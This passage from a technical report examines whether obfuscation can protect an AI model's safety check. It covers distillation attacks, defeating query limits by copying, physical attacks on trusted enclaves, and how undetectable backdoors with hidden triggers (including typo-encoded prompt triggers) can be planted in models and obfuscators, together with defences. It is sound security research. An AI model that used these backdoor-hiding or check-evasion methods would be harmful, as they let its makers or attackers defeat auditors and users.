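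Refused answers stay hidden only if they depend on something that users can't get from the permitted answers or from anywhere else. Skills seldom meet this condition. Suppose D would describe a refused photo as "a man in a blue coat leaning on a fence". A copy can learn about blue coats from photos of shop windows, leaning from statues and fences from fields, and it may combine them well enough to describe the refused photo. Facts can meet the condition more easily. If D could also name the man, the permitted answers wouldn't contain his name, and a copy couldn't infer it from them. An attacker would have to find the name elsewhere, for example in a public photo with a caption.

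So a perfectly obfuscated SD might stop people from using D to identify strangers but do much less to stop them from using a copy to describe strangers. Critch and Russell's developer wants to prevent both uses.

The developer could test this before release by training a copy on D's permitted answers and trying it on refused pictures. If the copy did well, no obfuscator could prevent the attack. The argument that replaces SD with a harmless program P would fail too, because anyone with P could train the same copy. If the copy did badly, that would be weaker evidence that the attack fails, because an attacker might collect more answers or know a better training method. An attacker can also wait, since the open models they can start from keep improving while the released D stays the same.

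### Mistakes in the check

An obfuscator has to preserve A's behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose A wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 photos of people. A user who runs a million such photos through SD gets about 100 descriptions that A should have blocked. If SD ran on a server, the developer could notice an account that had submitted a million photos and received about 999,900 refusals.

A better safety check would make fewer mistakes, but no check can be perfect for every model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter exists for some models, though they accept that these models may be contrived.

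A stricter A also refuses more harmless pictures. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic's new defences against distillation wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate applied to each request, a million honest requests could still produce up to 1,000 false alarms. A company that runs a server can look into complaints and adjust the filter the same day.

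Updating a downloaded program is harder, and it can help attackers. Suppose the developer finds that A accepts some photos of people at night, and releases a new version that refuses them. Anyone can run both versions on the same pictures. The pictures that only the old version accepts show what the developer fixed, and the old version will still describe them. This works even if the obfuscation is perfect, because it needs only the two programs' answers.

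A check that evaluates one input at a time also misses anything harmful only as part of a pattern. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like distillation. To detect the pattern, the check would need to store information about earlier requests.

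### Copying and restarting the program

A released program can't be relied on to keep a record of past events, because its user can reset it. Vitalik Buterin points out in *Obfuscation* that an obfuscated program can't prevent anyone from copying it, so it can't handle things like money, which depend on such a record.

Suppose A is the linear function with 100 weights, and the developer allows only 50 queries per copy to keep users from reaching 101. The program stores its count in an encrypted, signed file so that nobody can change it, but a user can save the whole program before the first query and restore it after the fiftieth. They can also make three copies and send them 50, 50 and 1 queries. A rule that shuts SD down after ten refusals fails in the same way.

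An expiry date has a similar problem. The program can't rely on the computer's clock, because the user can turn it back. The developer could have a server send out the date with a digital signature, and write SD so that it runs only with a signed date from before the deadline. But a user can save one of these signed messages and keep giving it to the program after the deadline.

The per-input permissions that *OML* proposes would avoid this. If a permission is valid for only one picture, a user who reuses it gets only the description they already have. To describe a new picture, they need a new permission, which the developer can count or refuse. Users can remove the permission check from *OML*'s practical versions, but perfect obfuscation could prevent that. Buterin suggests keeping the records on a blockchain, since no single user can roll it back. Either way, the program no longer works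 offline.

### What a server can do

The simplest way for a company to keep a reliable record of users' queries is to run the program on its own servers instead of releasing it. The three recommendations in the joint warning by the NSA, CISA and FBI all assume that the company does this: watch for suspicious accounts and requests, subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, and share information with other providers. An offline program could also alter its answers, but only based on the current input or a history that the user can erase.

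Keeping a model on a server doesn't completely stop determined companies from distilling it. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has banned thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week.

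A company with a server can change its defences after an attack starts. In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim about the number of *reasoning* tokens distillers extract, which doesn't show that they now get 90% fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the campaigns it detects. Even so, the developer of a downloaded SD could do nothing comparable for copies already in circulation, and wouldn't know that anyone was distilling them.

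### Keeping the program inside a protected chip

Trusted hardware, the secure hardware in *OML*'s comparison, is a compromise between running the program on a server and letting users download it. The program runs on the user's premises, but inside a protected part of a chip called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The chip encrypts the program's data in memory and can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. This signing, called *attestation*, lets a developer send D's decryption key only to a genuine chip running an unaltered SD.

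| | Server | Trusted hardware | Perfect obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can limit the number of queries | yes | yes, if the chip has a counter that users can't reset | no |
| Can suspend a user or recall the model | yes | only if the chip has to connect | no |
| Can work offline | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps inputs from the developer | no | yes | yes |
| Protects D from the machine's owner | yes, the developer owns it | not reliably | yes |

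Unlike strong obfuscation, trusted hardware is fast enough to use today, but it is vulnerable to physical attacks. Two research groups published such attacks on the same day in autumn 2025. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, let attackers read and alter data protected by either Intel's SGX or AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, decrypted SGX-protected data undetected, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* (2025). The equipment cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025).

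Both attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory. Within weeks, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue had extended WireTap to machines with newer memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. It extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms.

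Keysight notes that the threat models for this kind of hardware have always excluded physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against people with physical access. Schneier's view is the relevant one for a guarded model, because SD's developer is handing the machine to the person they want to keep out. A company that rents computers in a well-guarded data centre may reasonably ignore physical attacks. *OML* rated secure hardware as strong against an attacker who has the file, a year before these attacks. That rating now looks too generous, at least for the server processors that the researchers tested. Phones use different chips, and these results don't show how well those would resist physical attacks.

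The stolen attestation keys are a particular problem because the attacker no longer needs to run SD on a protected chip. An ordinary computer can use such a key to pass itself off as a genuine enclave and request D's decryption key from the developer. TEE.fail showed that the keys could also compromise the protection on Nvidia's AI chips and let attackers run AI programs with no protection. A chip maker can stop trusting a stolen key once it discovers the theft, but by then the attacker may have an unprotected D to copy and share.

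## How outsiders can inspect a program that hides its workings

So far, this report has treated the developer as honest and the user as the possible attacker. But users may also have reason to distrust the developer, who could release SD with a weak check or a secret code that switches the check off. *COA-Secure Obfuscation and Applications* (Canetti, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) calls obfuscation a boon for software creators but "a bane for users", who can no longer look inside a program and must trust its makers completely.

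Here is SD with a secret way around A:

```
function SD(scene):
    if scene contains the secret code:
        return D(scene)
    if A(scene) = true:
        return D(scene)
    else:
        return "unacceptable scene"
```

An auditor who read this code would notice the extra lines immediately. If SD were a virtual black box, the auditor could only submit pictures and read the answers. Suppose the secret code is 128 random bits, spread over the last digits of the pixel values. An auditor who had tried a billion codes per second since the universe began would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding it.

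### Backdoors that need no obfuscation

A backdoor lets anyone who knows a secret determine a program's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. The bank's tests on ordinary applications don't reveal the backdoor.

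If the bank can run the model but not inspect its weights, the company can plant a backdoor like this in any model. The changed digits contain a digital signature of the rest of the application, and the model approves every application with a valid signature. To find even one input on which this model's output differs from that of the same model without the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the part that verifies signatures. That paper and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) try to hide backdoors better in modern image classifiers.

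*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the auditor sees every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues could hide a backdoor from this auditor only in simple networks with one layer of random weights. The company trains the network honestly but puts a secret pattern in the supposedly random weights. For one kind of network, detecting the pattern would mean solving a variant of the Learning With Errors (LWE) problem. That backdoor gives its owner little advantage, though, because people who don't know the secret can find even stronger ways to fool the same network, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

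Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in deeper networks, as long as the first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and the later layers roughly preserve distances. The first layer multiplies the inputs by weights and adds up the results. Here is a tiny version with the weights 3, 5 and 4:

```
input (10, 20, 30):    3 × 10 + 5 × 20 + 4 × 30  =  250
after adding
(3, -1, -1):           3 × 13 + 5 × 19 + 4 × 29  =  250
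```

Adding (3, −1, −1) never affects the result, because 9 − 5 − 4 = 0, so the later layers receive the same value for both inputs. In a large network, the company chooses the weights so that it knows a change that almost cancels out. Under standard assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find one that works nearly as well. An auditor with unlimited computing power could, but honestly trained networks have such changes too, so finding one doesn't prove that the company planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on a network trained on small pictures of clothing.

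Banning obfuscated models would not get rid of undetectable backdoors, because some methods of planting them don't need obfuscation. But these methods work only in certain kinds of network, and obfuscation could remove that limit.

### Backdoors in obfuscated models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues suppose that companies routinely obfuscate their networks before releasing them. An honest company trains a network, converts it to a circuit, applies iO and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest company does the same but adds a trigger to the circuit just before applying iO:

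```
if stretch(last digits of the input) = stored number:
    return whatever the company wants
else:
    return the honest answer
```

Here "stretch" is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of a secret seed. The circuit contains the stretched number but not the seed. (The full version also requires a signature of the rest of the input, so a customer who sees one triggered input can't make others.)

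The proof that the trigger is undetectable starts by replacing the stored number with a truly random one. No efficient method can notice the change, because the generator's output looks random. A 128-bit seed can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible numbers, so the random number has at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching any seed. If no seed matches, the trigger can never fire, and the circuit always gives the honest answer. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) then makes this circuit indistinguishable from the honest one, once both are padded to the same size. So even an auditor with every weight can't tell a backdoored network from an honestly obfuscated one.

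The argument for protecting SD's check is incomplete because nobody has shown that a harmless program P exists for a trained network. For the backdoor, the honest program is a suitable P. So iO would provably hide a backdoor in SD, even though nobody can yet prove that iO would keep A in place.

In a language model, the trigger could switch control to a second, malicious model. The user would have to hide the seed in the prompt, for example by using a correct spelling for 0 and a common typo for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 places where a typo could appear. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists, but don't build one.

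Their theorem also assumes one-way functions and an efficient iO, so nobody could carry out the attack today. Because it compares the backdoored network only with honestly obfuscated ones, it doesn't show how to hide a backdoor in an ordinary model file. It also doesn't guarantee that the trigger will survive. A user might remove it by adding a little noise to the last digits of a picture's pixel values, or by having another model correct the typos in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues accept this but expect that a company could design a trigger to get around any particular defence.

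### Recognizing or removing a trigger

Backdoors are harder to hide if the attacker can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model to recognize triggers, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognizes them too. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and the proof doesn't cover a company that sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, both of which SD's developer could do.

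A user could also try to recognize a trigger as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker must change a program's answer for one randomly chosen input while leaving almost all others the same. The defender then gets a program and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. An efficient defence exists for any class of programs that is easy to learn from examples. For general circuits, iO together with puncturable keys rules out an efficient defence that always works, though a defence might still work for a particular model.

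In some cases, users can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers, and its maker has secretly sabotaged the sum 47 + 38. The user picks a random number, say 21, and asks for three different calculations:

```
47 + 21  =  68
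38 - 21  =  17
68 + 17  =  85
```

The program never adds 47 and 38 directly. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, in case one of the other calculations is also wrong.

This method needs only the program's answers, so it would work on an obfuscated program. But it relies on a rule that connects the answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a similar rule for recognizing people in pictures.

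The 2022 paper considers two cruder methods. One is to train the model a little more, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive this. The other is to add noise to every input. This requires knowing roughly how much a trigger changes the input, and enough noise to disable the trigger may also make the model useless.

### Obfuscation tools that plant backdoors

An honest developer can also release a backdoored program by accident, because most developers use other people's obfuscators and some of these are malicious. Banerjee and Galbraith, in *On the Possibility of Malicious Obfuscation* (2025), mention Pyobfgood, which added data-stealing code to the Python programs it obfuscated. They study a subtler attack, in which an obfuscator makes every program it processes accept the same secret master password.

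A clumsily added master password is easy to catch. Suppose a program should accept only inputs that match a secret pattern. The obfuscation tool could make it accept the master password too by turning every position where the password and the pattern differ into a wildcard. But a developer who knows the pattern can change a matching input one bit at a time and see that the program still accepts some inputs it should reject.

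Banerjee and Galbraith show how to avoid this in a published obfuscator for patterns. In a simplified version, the program stores two points for each input bit, and the user picks the ones that match the input. The program accepts if the chosen points lie on a straight line through (0, 0). For the pattern 10, it stores:

```
              bit is 0    bit is 1
first bit     (2, ?)      (3, 6)
second bit    (4, 8)      (5, ?)
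```

Input 10 selects (3, 6) and (4, 8), which both lie on the line y = 2x. An honest tool replaces the question marks in (2, ?) and (5, ?) with random numbers, so other inputs almost certainly fail. A dishonest tool uses 8 and 20, which puts both points on the line y = 4x, so the program also accepts 01. It still rejects 00 and 11, which each select one point from each line.

With a two-bit pattern, the developer could try all four inputs. Real patterns are much longer and use curves instead of lines, and the obfuscator hides the numbers as exponents. Even a developer who knows the pattern can't tell that the supposedly random points lie on a second curve.

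Banerjee and Galbraith plant similar backdoors in lockable obfuscation. They also identify two obfuscators that don't allow this attack, one for point functions and one for programs that accept any input within a few bits of a secret. They don't study obfuscators for whole AI models, but they plant their backdoors the same way as the company that trained the bank's model, by replacing random numbers with carefully chosen ones.

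### Letting an auditor repeat the obfuscation

An auditor could inspect SD before the developer obfuscates it, but must then confirm that the released file came from the program they inspected. In Banerjee and Galbraith, *Auditable Obfuscation* (2023), the obfuscation tool derives all its random choices from one short seed. The auditor gets the original program, the seed and the obfuscated file. They run an unmodified copy of the tool on the original program with the same seed and check that the output is identical to the obfuscated file. An app store could do this for the programs it sells.

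The proof guarantees that an approved file is as faithful to the original program as one made by an honest tool. A dishonest tool could still try many seeds and choose among the results, but this isn't enough to break the guarantee. The proof covers only the obfuscation, so the auditor also has to judge the original program. A backdoor hidden in D's weights could pass unnoticed.

Users have to trust the auditor to be competent and honest. The developer also has to trust the auditor with an unprotected copy of D, and anyone who stole that copy wouldn't need to remove A.

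Banerjee and Galbraith offer this as a proof of concept. It needs no new cryptography, so a developer could use it with an ordinary obfuscator whose maker lets the auditor see how it works. With iO, the auditor would have to repeat an already impractical computation. Checking a random sample of the steps would be quicker but could miss a backdoor.

### Proving a property of the hidden program

With verifiable obfuscation, the developer states a property of the hidden program and users run a test to confirm that the program has it, so they don't need an auditor to see the source code. For SD, the property could be that the program always runs a certain published A first and refuses whenever A does. This would rule out the secret code in the opening example without revealing D.

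The test would not rule out every backdoor, because it can confirm only a precisely stated property. Nobody can state precisely which of a trained model's odd answers are sabotage and which are unintended mistakes.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the proof is a single message, it normally relies on random numbers that both sides trust. A developer who could choose these numbers might be able to prove false statements. *Verifiable Functional Encryption* (Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) avoids the need for trusted numbers by using a weaker kind of proof, which hides only which of several possible explanations is the true one. The developer obfuscates the program three times and proves that at least two of the copies behave identically and have the stated property. The user runs all three and takes the majority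 answer.

This triples the computation needed to run the program. It also weakens indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which then hides the difference between two programs only if there is a short proof that they behave identically. That could matter for SD, since a harmless P might exist without any short proof that it matches SD.

Canetti and colleagues remove this restriction. In their design, the user's test produces the final program, so even an honest developer doesn't know which obfuscated version the user will get. They prove that a program produced by the test almost certainly has the stated property. The design requires one-way functions and iO with subexponential security. Users of either design can trust the mathematics instead of the developer, but both need iO, so neither is practical yet.

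If A has to stay secret, the developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides A but prevents the developer from changing it later. A regulator would privately inspect A, check that it matches the commitment, and approve it. The developer would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the released program runs the committed A on every input. Users would have to trust the regulator's judgement of A and, for some kinds of proof, whoever generated the shared random numbers.

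People already use short zero-knowledge proofs for smaller statements. Here the proof would have to cover the obfuscation of an entire model, including how the tool generated its random numbers, since that is where Banerjee and Galbraith hid their backdoors. Even then, it would show only that the program contains A. The check could still be a bad one, and an attacker might be able to remove it.

### Publishing or hiding the check

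People who want developers to publish their checks argue that outsiders will find gaps the developer missed, as researchers did once they had worked out the Stable Diffusion filter's hidden list. People who favor secrecy argue that publishing a check shows attackers how to get past it. With A's weights, an attacker can calculate how to alter a refused picture until A accepts it, which takes much less work than trial and error.

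Secrecy protects a check less when users can download it and test it as often as they like. It may also hinder auditors more than attackers, because auditors want to find every gap while an attacker needs only one. The best time to publish a check is before the software is released, while the developer can still fix gaps that outsiders find.

Critch and Russell's developer could avoid much of the conflict by publishing A and hiding only D. A chemistry model's list of forbidden topics, for example, may be too dangerous to publish. The model's developer could still publish the categories the safety check blocks and how often it fails, and show the full list only to auditors.

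Laws about filters could create other problems. Suppose a law lets companies release a model if it includes an approved check, and defines what the check must block. Lawmakers would have to write the definition before anyone knows much about which uses cause harm, and they might be slow to change it. A company with an approved check could claim to have done its duty even if its model caused harm that the definition left out. Critics of the check might find it harder to be heard. The law might also treat everyone who wants an unfiltered model as a likely criminal, including researchers who want to study what the filter conceals.

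Obfuscation would make gaps in the definition harder to notice, and old copies of the program would keep applying that definition after the law had changed. Lawmakers could make approvals expire and give independent researchers access to the unfiltered model, but each extra copy of that model would increase the risk of a leak.
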